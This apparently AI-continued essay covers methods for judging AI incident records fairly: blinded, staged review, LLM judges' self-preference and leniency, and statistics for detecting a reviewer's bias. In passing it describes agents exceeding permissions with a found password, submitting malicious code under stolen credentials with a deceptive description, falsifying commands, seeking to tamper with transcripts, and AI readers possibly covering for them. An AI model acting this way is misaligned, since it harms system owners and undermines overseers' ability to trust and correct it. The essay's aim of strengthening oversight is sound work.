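In many drug trials, a committee decides which events count. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual process. A doctor at the hospital first judges whether a patient has had an event such as a stroke. The hospital then sends scans, notes or video to a central group of experts, who judge the case again without knowing which treatment the patient received. Most trials use the experts' verdict in the analysis. Over 80% of published cardiovascular trials report using such a committee, according to *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results*.

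These committees often make little difference to a trial's result. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* reports that in a trial of 4,881 patients with a minor stroke or a brief warning attack, the committee's verdicts gave much the same result as the hospital doctors' own. But those doctors did not know who was taking the drug either, so there was little bias for the committee to remove. An AI developer's staff nearly always know whose model they are reviewing, so a blinded committee has more bias to correct.

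Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded committees from their 2012 review because the members often know the first assessor's verdict or see only events that someone has already reported. A committee that sees only reported events can't count a stroke that the hospital left out. An AI committee would likewise miss unflagged incidents if it saw only those a developer had flagged, so it should also receive a random sample of unflagged logs, without being told which logs were flagged.

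Committees can also be too strict. In PARAGON-HF, a trial of a heart failure drug, the result was borderline based on the committee's verdicts but favourable based on the hospital doctors' reports, or on a second expert review that accepted probable events. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* points out that committees may reject real events because the paperwork is incomplete. AI transcripts that end early could cause the same problem, so a committee needs to be able to record an incident as "probable".

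### An order of release for one incident file

Sequential unmasking suits AI incidents best because assessors still see the context they need, but only after forming a first impression without it. Someone who will not judge the case holds the file and releases it in stages, saving a dated copy of the assessor's judgement before each release.

| Stage | The assessor sees | The assessor writes |
|---|---|---|
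| Actions | Commands, files opened and the system's replies, in order | What happened, how serious it looks, and how confident they are |
| System context | The instructions, permissions and safeguards, then the agent's written reasoning | Whether the agent had permission, what caused the incident, and what stopped it |
| Developer's explanation | The developer's account and its own severity rating | Whether the judgement changes, and which fact changed it |

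One example is the agent that found an administrator's password while repairing a program. In the first stage, the assessor sees that the agent logged in to a storage server, copied 200 files, hit a limit and tried twice more. They might write that this is serious unless the agent had permission. In the second stage, they learn that nobody had given the agent the password and that the limit was only meant to keep the server from overloading. They then write that the agent had no permission and was contained by luck.

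Then the developer explains that an engineer left the password in the file by mistake, and that agents do this sort of thing every week. The mistake helped cause the incident, so the assessor adds it to the list of causes. The frequency is no reason to lower the severity rating and might be a reason to raise it. If the developer can show that the server held only dummy files, the assessor may well choose a lower rating, and anyone who reads the case file later can see why.

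The agent's written reasoning comes after its actions because it can be persuasive and wrong, as Anthropic learned after its July assessment.

Three rounds of judgement take time, so this procedure makes sense for a few dozen serious incidents. For thousands of routine logs, it would be more practical to have blind coders do only the first stage and pass on anything that worries them.

### What to mask and what it costs

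Whoever keeps the file should remove the names of the developer and the model, since most stakes depend on them. The release date should go too, because an assessor who knows that a launch is due on Friday also knows what a severe rating would disrupt. Elapsed times can replace calendar dates to keep the order of events clear.

Earlier severity ratings, including any from software, should stay hidden until the last stage. In the facial recognition experiment, participants also saw more resemblance in faces that the software had supposedly scored as a close match, although those scores were random.

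Masking often fails. Someone who works with Claude every day may recognise its phrasing, and the names of tools and folders can reveal the developer. Rewriting the agent's text would hide its style but could remove evidence, such as whether the agent mentioned permission. It is better to leave the text unchanged and ask coders to guess the developer after each log. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* suggests a similar check for trials, where an assessor choosing between two treatments should be right no more than about half the time. With equal numbers of logs from four developers, chance alone would give about 25 correct guesses in 100, so 40 correct guesses would mean that the coders can sometimes identify the developer despite the masking.

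Masking cannot disguise a famous incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, which anyone who follows the field would recognise. For such incidents, only controlling the order in which information is released and keeping ratings hidden are of much use.

Masking also removes information that assessors need. An outsider with an anonymous log, for example, may mistake a network fault for misconduct. The second stage should supply facts such as how often an error normally occurs, preferably as figures that someone can check. A fault is more urgent in a model that millions of people will use next week than in a prototype, but the release date doesn't change what happened, so whoever makes the release decision can consider it afterwards.

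The person who masks the data may also have a stake. A developer's employee could remove a revealing detail along with the names, so an outside group should keep the originals and a list of everything removed. Hróbjartsson and colleagues consider blinding assessors a minor task compared with setting up a trial, but AI logs are longer than most patient files and full of identifying details, so masking them would probably take more work.

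Blind coding is not yet established practice for AI incidents. Anthropic's staff knew whose models had broken into outside systems, and Wijk and colleagues read OpenAI's transcripts in OpenAI's own offices. The evidence for blinding comes from other fields, and medicine's estimates of bias, such as 36%, may not apply to unblinded reviewers of AI logs. Still, a developer could begin by hiding the first reviewer's severity rating from the second, which takes almost no effort and works even when everyone knows whose model it is.

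## Using AI models to read the records

Blind coding and staged release both depend on someone having time to read the records, which nobody has for the largest incidents. Wijk and colleagues received roughly 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, often many millions of tokens long. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read even a 2-million-token transcript, and about 65 working years to read 1,300 of that length. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They say the work would otherwise have been "completely infeasible" in that time.

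A model has no salary at stake, but its assessments can still be consistently biased, as if it had a stake. It may rate text it wrote more highly than other text, which researchers call self-preference. It may judge its own actions, or those of a related model, too leniently. It may also adopt the viewpoint of the text it reads, so that an agent's excuses end up in the summary. These effects need different remedies. Hiding the author's name may prevent self-preference, but it doesn't keep a persuasive excuse out of the summary.

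### Preference for its own output

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that AI judges favoured their own summaries of news articles, and that the models best at recognising their own writing favoured it most. But a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Later studies therefore looked only at cases where the judge's answer was worse. A model that gets a question wrong, though, is probably also bad at judging answers to it, and may pick its own by guessing.

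Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guesswork from favouritism. They replaced the judge's poor answer with an equally poor one from another model and checked how often the judge voted for it. They counted as self-preference only the extent to which the judge voted for its own poor answer more often than for the replacement. They reran four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all, and about 10% of the measured bias remained. On a general-knowledge exam, the model Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time, but only 19 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers.

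For GPT-4, one of the models in the 2024 study, the effect reversed: it favored its own inferior news summaries about 20 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was biased against its own summaries, because there were only 163 of them and another AI model decided which were inferior, but the original finding no longer looks secure.

Some self-preference remained, mostly in larger models. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting reduced it in some models and increased it in others. Individual judges can also differ widely from the average. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to correct judges' scores, compared how each judge rated its own answers with how the other judges rated them. On one benchmark, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them. An assessor therefore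 has to test the particular model that will read the records.

### Knowing whose work it is

Newer models' judgments seem to depend more on what the models are told about a text's author than on the text itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models then scored one another's choices, which contained no prose and so no writing style to recognise. Without authorship labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

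They then told the judges that a selection was "your own" or came from another language model, whether or not this was true. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was in the same direction in all ten models. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by less, 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and slightly lowered the scores for feasibility.

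*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are lenient when rating their own risky actions, which is closer to reading incident logs than the work with story ingredients. Ten models wrote code or used tools, then rated what they had done. They were shown the action for review in a new conversation or asked to rate it in a follow-up message in the conversation where they had just acted.

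Models rated the same actions more mildly when asked in a follow-up question. In one test, a model asked this way was five times more likely to approve code containing a security flaw that someone had tricked it into writing. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 in the original one. Shifts towards harsher ratings were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, but their stake is unlikely to explain a result that reflects badly on Anthropic's own model.

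Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect, but they describe differences of up to half a point on a ten-point scale as small. The label effect in Chae and colleagues' story experiment was about that size, so the two results conflict less than their wording suggests. Both fit a model that is slightly biased when a label names it as the author and much more biased when it has just taken the action itself.

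The bias mostly disappeared when models rated code that another model had written. A developer that tests its monitoring software on a fixed set of old examples will therefore overestimate the software. In one comparison, a monitor ranked working code above broken code 99% of the time on such examples, but only about 90% of the time on code it had just written.

There is less evidence on whether models favour their maker. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and others in which models from three companies judged blog posts with real model names attached. The name Claude raised scores from every judge, and the name Gemini lowered them, even when Gemini was judging. This looks more like an effect of each name's reputation than favouritism towards the judge's own maker. Another 2025 study, by Spiliopoulou and others, found that models prefer the output of related models, but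 Roytburg and colleagues point out that it did not separate cases where the output deserved the preference from cases where it did not. None of these experiments shows whether Claude reads an Anthropic incident more leniently than an OpenAI one. Anyone with a few hundred logs could test this by swapping the developers' names.

### Same data, different instructions

A model's analysis can also reflect the stake of whoever writes its instructions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the immigration survey that Breznau's teams had analysed. They told each agent, in a short paragraph, that it held pro-immigration or anti-immigration views. They also asked for a rigorous analysis, without asking for any particular result.

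The pro-immigration agents tended to find that immigration raised support for welfare, while the anti-immigration agents tended to find that it lowered support. Miao and colleagues calculate that the gap between the camps was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. This comparison is shaky because Auspurg and Brüderl have disputed the human gap, but their dispute doesn't affect the finding that the agents disagreed. The two camps still disagreed, though by less, after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

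Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then picked one to report. In the first round, the anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents got almost the same results. One anti-immigration agent took a weak negative link as evidence for its view, while a pro-immigration agent attributed much the same link to differences between countries and adjusted for them. The two groups' results moved further apart with each round, and at the end the agents tended to report a result that suited their views better than their recent average did.

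Reviewers could not have caught this by checking the finished reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and in a sample of 40, most of the human experts passed 31. An agent reading incident logs could go wrong in the same way. If its instructions include the claim that faulty test setups cause most odd behaviour, it may look for a setup fault behind every alarming transcript and find a plausible one each time.

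*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 4,946 analyses of three datasets. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the instructions encouraged them to hunt for support than when the instructions called the hypothesis implausible. But calling it plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Miao's agents may have been easier to sway because they held a belief of their own and had 100 chances to find a result that supported it.

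Bertran and colleagues also had a better way of catching the bias. Their AI auditor read each agent's whole working record, whereas Miao's reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which agents were told to seek confirmation, compared with just over a fifth of the others. The runs that passed were still biased, so this kind of audit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data. Anyone who uses AI to read incident records should do the same, since readers can't otherwise tell what the model was told to look for.

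### GPT-5.6 Sol reads its own transcripts

OpenAI's last delivery to Wijk and colleagues contained 1,196 transcripts. Of these, 122 recorded runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was used to read them, and the rest came from an unreleased OpenAI model.

Some of the reading agents' errors were ordinary. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators were more worried that GPT-5.6 Sol often sided with the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The reading agent never explicitly described this as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another reading agent review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the other agents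 on the message board had approved the submission. Those agents were also taking part in the attack, so their approval did little to excuse it.

Wijk and colleagues fear that their report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' deception and exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The evidence is one team's observation, not an experiment, and it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own runs more leniently than the other model's. A model from another developer could settle that by rereading both sets of runs.

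The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. During the incident, copies of it had joined other agents in activity they knew to be out of bounds, and reading about this might have encouraged the agents reading the records to cover for them. The investigators noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have. The experiments by Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model could also skew a summary without intending to deceive, since models in those tests judged themselves leniently without any sign of a plan. Such leniency would affect someone relying on the summary in much the same way as a lie.

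Much of the analysis came from sweeps, in which the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour. The wording of the search greatly affected the results. A strict sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser sweeps found around 50%. The sweep that found 96 transcripts with falsified commands missed the falsification by the agent that had founded the message board. The investigators had no time to read much of the model's output for three of the twelve sweeps.

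They checked what they could by hand, but the reading agents had written more than a thousand pages, and short extracts made little sense without the surrounding text. A reading agent had also picked out most of the passages they read, so the check could expose exaggerations but not incidents the agent had missed. Wijk and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

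### Models that grade their own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. A second round of tests, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. By Roytburg's reasoning, this may not be self-preference, because the models might like any AI-written work or might fail to recognize what made the human work better. In either case, a developer shouldn't let a model decide whether its own incident summary is better than an engineer's.

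Anthropic has used its models' ratings to estimate how much of its research and development Claude leads. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude's ratings consistently overstate its role, both figures are too high, but a constant bias can't easily explain such a steep rise. It could still have raised the August figure from, say, 15% to 26%. The level matters too, because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Researchers could check the estimate by rating a random sample of their own projects before seeing Claude's ratings.

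### Testing people before models

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses AI models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how the team tested eight models. Two reviewers first classified ten incidents separately on five scales, including the severity of the harm and its cause. The team measured how often the reviewers agreed, had them settle their differences, and then compared the models' answers with the agreed answers. Without measuring the reviewers' agreement, the team could not have known whether a model that disagreed with a reviewer was wrong or the case was hard. The reviewers agreed only moderately well on regulatory risk and less well on severity.

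At first, several models matched the human level on three of the five scales. On the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five scales. The models' errors on the EU scale didn't lean strongly either way, with 57% too low and 43% too high.

The test used only ten incidents, and on some scales a single one moved the score by ten percentage points. Ten is too few to show whether Claude is lenient about incidents involving Claude. MIT also used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the clarifications and then ranked first using them. MIT plans to hold back some incidents for the next test, which would avoid testing the instructions on the incidents used to improve them.

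The comparison also makes the models look better than they are. Suppose each reviewer independently picks the right one of two categories 80% of the time. They will agree with each other only 68% of the time, so a model that is right 70% of the time will beat the "human level" even though it is less accurate than either reviewer. It would be fairer to score both the model and a third reviewer against the agreed labels, using a reviewer who had no part in settling them.

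Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, followed a similar order in building a judge of how AI models report the news. They fixed the experts' standards before adjusting the judge, so nobody could bend the standards to suit it. The judge's assessments were much closer to the experts' than an ordinary model's were. All five researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds such judges, so somebody else should repeat the test. Such a judge may also need retesting as models change. Under the heading "Human Judges Remain Necessary", the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge of freelance work that the centre had calibrated on earlier models.

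### Safeguards and their limits

An assessor can have models from two or more developers read the same records separately, and send every disagreement to a person. Ideally, none of the models took part in the incident. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with opposite stakes, because models learn from much of the same text and might all wrongly accept the same excuse. A developer may refuse to show secret transcripts to a competitor's model. It could run an openly available model on its own computers instead, though that model would probably be less capable.

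The assessor can mask a log for a model as for a person, and should also present it in a fresh conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that doing so mostly avoids the leniency they measured. Even with both steps, a model may still sympathise with the agent in the log, so staged release is as useful for models as for people.

As with any search, people should also read a random sample of the material the model did not flag. Whole transcripts are too long for this, but a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so one person could read 300 of them in two working weeks. Some passages, though, would make no sense without hours of extra reading.

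The most direct way to test whether the instructions produced the conclusion is to reverse the prompt. The assessor asks one copy of the model to make the strongest honest case that an incident was serious and another to make the case that it was minor, with both citing exact passages. If the severity rating follows the prompt, the model's opinion is weak evidence and a person has to read the passages. In the malicious-code case, a copy arguing for seriousness would have had a strong reason to point out the false description. But a model can usually find something to say for either side, as Miao's agents did with scrambled data, so the assessor shouldn't assume that the truth lies halfway between the two cases.

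## Measuring whether conclusions follow the assessor's stake

Blind coding, rules written in advance and reversed prompts leave less room for bias, but they don't measure how much remains. Measuring the remaining bias requires having two groups with different stakes code the same records separately, then comparing their answers.

Suppose a developer's staff and a team of outside reviewers each code the same 200 incident records as serious or not serious, without seeing the other group's answers.

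| | Outsiders: serious | Outsiders: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: serious | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Developer: not serious | 34 | 134 | 168 |
| Total | 58 | 142 | 200 |

If a release is paused at 50 serious incidents, it would go ahead under the developer's count of 32 but be paused under the outsiders' count of 58.

### Why agreement is not enough

The groups gave the same answer for 158 of the 200 records, or 79%, but two groups that call most records harmless will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. The developer called 16% of the records serious and the outsiders 29%. If each group had assigned its labels at random at these rates, both would have said "serious" for 4.6% of the records (16% of 29%) and "not serious" for 59.6% (84% of 71%), so they would have agreed 64.3% of the time. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance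 by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible, which gives (0.790 − 0.643) / (1 − 0.643) = 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Neither figure shows which group is harsher. If the 34 and the 8 were swapped, the developer would become the harsher group, but both figures would stay the same. If the 42 disagreements split evenly, 21 each way, kappa would fall slightly, to 0.40, even though neither group would be harsher. A company that reports "79% agreement with outside reviewers" has therefore not shown whether its staff are lenient.

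Kappa also depends on how common serious incidents are. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined dogs' eyes to decide which dogs were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18, because they passed nearly every eye and chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. When Kowalska and colleagues kept the seven disagreements but rebalanced the data so that about half the eyes failed, kappa rose to 0.77. Serious incidents are rare in most AI logs, so a low kappa there may be weak evidence about the assessors.

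Calculating agreement separately for each label is useful. In the example, 86% of the "not serious" labels match one from the other group, compared with 53% of the "serious" labels. A reader who saw only the overall figure of 79% would miss how little the groups agree about the incidents that matter most.

### Testing the direction

McNemar's test excludes the 158 records on which the groups agree and uses only the 42 on which they differ. Random error alone should split these about 21 each way, but the split was 34 to 8. The test squares the difference between these counts and divides by their total, which gives a chi-squared value: (34 − 8)² / (34 + 8) = 16.1. A value this large would arise by chance about once in 16,000 tries, far below the usual cut-off of one in 20 (p < 0.001). The gap between the groups is 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 19.

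This is clear directional disagreement, with the developer's staff the milder group, but the test cannot show who is right.

When there are few disagreements, the version of the McNemar test can determine whether a result is significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested before and after a transplant. Seven children's results changed in one direction and one child's changed in the other. The standard version gives p = 0.034 and the "exact" version gives p = 0.070, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. The paper finds the exact version too cautious and recommends a compromise called mid-p, which gives p = 0.039. Assessors should name the version in their pre-registered plan.

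McNemar's test also assumes that each disagreement is a separate piece of evidence. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses an adjusted version because each pair of people answered several questions. Incident records cause the same problem. If 20 of the 34 records came from a single attack by a group of agents, the two groups may have disagreed about that attack only once. Counting it once gives a split of 15 to 8, which chance would produce about one time in seven.

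### Seeded records

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between two raters, from validity, which is a rater's agreement with a known standard. McNemar's test and kappa deal only with reliability. To find out which rater is right, an organiser can mix in seeded records, whose correct answers are known.

A seeded record can come from running an agent in a sandbox where the organiser knows exactly what access it had, or from an old incident whose facts nobody disputes. People with opposite stakes should agree on the correct answers beforehand, using the same scoring criteria as for the real records. The coders should not be able to tell which records are seeded.

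Suppose the organiser adds 80 seeded records to the 200 real ones, 40 of them serious and 40 not.

| | Developer | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Serious records flagged, out of 40 | 24 | 34 |
| Harmless records flagged, out of 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 85% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 1.90 | 2.07 |
| Criterion | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Sensitivity is the share of serious records that a group flags, and specificity is the share of harmless records that it does not flag. The developer has lower sensitivity but higher specificity, so neither figure shows which group is more skilled.

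Signal detection theory separates an assessor's skill from their willingness to raise an alarm. It assumes that the assessor forms an impression of how serious each record is and flags those above a threshold. Serious records give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from serious and non-serious records form overlapping bell curves. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies this model to doctors deciding which patients to refer for possible cancer. A doctor who raises the threshold refers fewer healthy patients but also fewer patients who need a referral.

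Discrimination, or d-prime, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A d-prime of zero means the assessor can't tell serious records from harmless ones. To calculate d-prime, an analyst converts the two flagging rates into z-scores, which are positions on a standard bell curve, and subtracts the z-score for harmless records from the z-score for serious ones. The developer's 60% becomes 0.253 and its 5% becomes −1.645, so its d-prime is 1.90. The outsiders' 85% and 15% become 1.036 and −1.036, so their d-prime is 2.07.

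The criterion is the line's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* calculates it as minus half the sum of the two z-scores. A higher value means more reluctance to flag. The criterion is 0.70 for the developer and zero for the outsiders.

The two groups therefore tell serious records from harmless ones about equally well, but they differ in how much evidence they need before calling a record serious. With 80 seeded records, the 0.17 difference in d-prime could easily be due to chance, but the difference in criterion probably isn't, since its 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 1.2.

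A difference in skill produces a different pattern. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices judged whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. The experts recognised 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%, but the experts correctly rejected 88% of the non-matching pairs and the novices only 48%. Pooling each group's answers gives a d-prime of about 1.9 for the experts and 0.5 for the novices. If the developer's staff had scored like the experts and the outsiders like the novices, the developer's milder reading would deserve more trust.

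Coders should give a best guess on every seeded record, even if they would rather answer "inconclusive". Robson and colleagues describe a study in which professional handwriting examiners got 73% of cases right and called 23% inconclusive, while novices got 80% right and called 8% inconclusive. The professionals made fewer outright errors, so which group did better depends on how one counts the inconclusive answers. Robson and colleagues suggest asking separately for a best guess and for whether the evidence is sufficient. Without the best-guess question, an assessor with a stake could call every inconvenient record inconclusive.

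### Correcting the counts

The seeded records also make it possible to correct each group's count of the real ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for AI judges with the Rogan-Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and works equally well for people:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the developer, this is (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.11 / 0.55. For the outsiders, it is (0.29 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1), or 0.14 / 0.70. Both come to 20%, or 40 records.

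If 40 of the 200 records are serious, we would expect the developer to flag 60% of those (24) and 5% of the 160 harmless ones (8), for a total of 32. We would expect the outsiders to flag 34 serious records and 24 harmless ones, for a total of 58. The developer's count is 8 too low and the outsiders' is 18 too high, so the group with the more obvious stake comes closer to the correct total.

Which reading is better depends on how bad a missed incident is compared with a false alarm. The developer's staff missed 16 serious incidents, while the outsiders missed six. The developer did better if the two errors are equally bad, with 24 errors to the outsiders' 30, but the outsiders did better if a missed incident is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Two equally skilled groups could reach these different results simply because they weigh the two errors differently, and the figures don't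 distinguish that from the effect of a stake.

Real data would rarely match this closely. With 40 seeded records of each kind, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 2% to 34% for the developer and from 1% to 34% for the outsiders. Ten times as many seeded records would narrow the developer's interval to roughly 11% to 31%. Lee and colleagues also show that an uneven mix of harmless and serious seeded records can help. Most real records are harmless, so small errors about harmless records add up, and their rule gives a little over two harmless seeded records for each serious one here. Robson and colleagues recommend equal numbers, but their aim is to compare skill.

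The correction assumes that assessors make errors at the same rate on seeded and real records. If the real incidents are subtler and the developer catches only 40% of them, the true share is 31%, or 63 records, and the release should stop. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes an AI judge that marked biology answers from two models. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model and 1.09 for the other. The correction formula divides by the amount by which this sum exceeds 1, so a sum close to 1 magnifies small errors. Applying one set of error rates to both models produced a confident comparison that favoured the wrong one. Seeded records should therefore come from the same model as the real ones and cover the same kinds of incident.

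### Patterns in finished work

When it isn't possible to have two groups recode the records, other tests look for signs that a stake influenced an assessor's finished work, though each sign can also have an innocent cause.

Results may cluster just on the safe side of a limit, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did. Testing for this requires the exact values of many results judged against the same limit. Suppose the limit is 50 incidents, and 18 evaluations report 45 to 49 while only five report 50 to 54. The two ranges should normally contain similar numbers of evaluations, and chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 90 tries. But a developer that repairs and retests a model until it passes will produce the same cluster honestly, so the analyst also needs the results of the earlier, failed attempts. A single result just under a limit, such as Anthropic's estimate of slightly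 less than a doubling, is not enough to show that the assessor's stake affected the conclusion.

A report's conclusion may be more favourable than its results, as Yank and colleagues found in reviews of blood-pressure drugs. To test for this, an analyst needs reports with full results from assessors with and without a stake. Readers who don't know who wrote each report judge its results without seeing its conclusion, and the analyst compares their judgement with the original conclusion. If only the assessors with a stake wrote conclusions more favourable than their results, the stake is a likely cause.

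An assessor's exclusions may all help one side. Leaving out a serious record always lowers the count of serious incidents, so the analyst should check whether the exclusions remove serious records unusually often. To do this, the analyst needs a log of the exclusions and the excluded records themselves. Suppose the developer's staff drop 30 records as incomplete, and a blind coder finds that 15 of them are serious. If serious incidents make up 20% of all records, we would expect about six, and chance alone would produce 15 or more only about once in 4,000 times. The excess may still not come from the developer's stake, because an agent that attacks a server may also crash the logging, and serious incidents would then leave more incomplete records.

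When many assessors have rated overlapping sets of records, a regression can estimate the effect of the stake. It models each rating as the sum of a record effect, the effect of the assessor's stake and random error. The record effect accounts for everything about the record itself, including its seriousness, so the estimate comes only from differences between people who read the same record. In the 200-record example, the estimate is 13 percentage points, the same as simple subtraction gives. Regression becomes useful when several people hold each kind of stake and the analyst knows their experience and access, because it can adjust for those differences too. It should not adjust for choices such as merging repeats, since a stake may affect ratings through those choices. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (2025) measures AI judges' leniency relative to clinicians separately from whether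 they rank responses in the same order, which is useful because a lenient judge can still rank well.

The comparison would reveal more if the developer's staff also coded a rival's records. Suppose they flag 13 points fewer than the outsiders on their own company's records but only two points fewer on the rival's. A general habit of leniency would affect both sets of records, so it can't explain the other 11 points. The staff's stake might explain them, but so might their better knowledge of their own systems. The staff may also like to see a rival look bad, which would exaggerate the difference.

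### Experts who disagree without a stake

One assessor can be consistently more lenient than another even when neither has anything obvious to gain. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. They didn't know which of four AI models had written each response. After practising with the scoring rules for 90 minutes, they scored the responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the likelihood of harm.

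The psychiatrists agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The 34-to-8 split between the developer and the outsiders in the 200-record example, or 4.25 to 1, is not much more lopsided.

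Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists to find out why. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and C stressed the person's culture and circumstances. They disagreed most over whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. C gave 92% of responses a 2 on this because C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

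Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, since the psychiatrists disagreed about values rather than what the rules meant. That seems too strong for this quality. A written rule on whether a response needs an explicit reminder would have brought the scores much closer, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about whether the rule was wise. Jafari and colleagues also present C as the most demanding rater throughout. This is uncertain because they describe 5 as the best score on every quality but then interpret C's high harm scores as more harm.

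Experts disagreed more over responses about suicide than over those about ADHD. The difference was only 0.14 points on the five-point scale, but it suggests that honest assessors may differ most over the gravest incidents. Adding experts would not necessarily reduce the disagreement. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that when the researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness.

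Other panels have agreed more closely. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI models, two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far a response soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on criteria that researchers had developed with clinicians for responses to people with psychosis. How much assessors disagree therefore depends on what they are judging and how clearly it is defined.

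For AI incidents, MIT's two reviewers had a kappa of 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on regulatory risk. Those kappas include partial credit for ratings that nearly matched, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 0.41 in the example, but they suggest that 0.41 is not unusual for reviewers with no evident stake.

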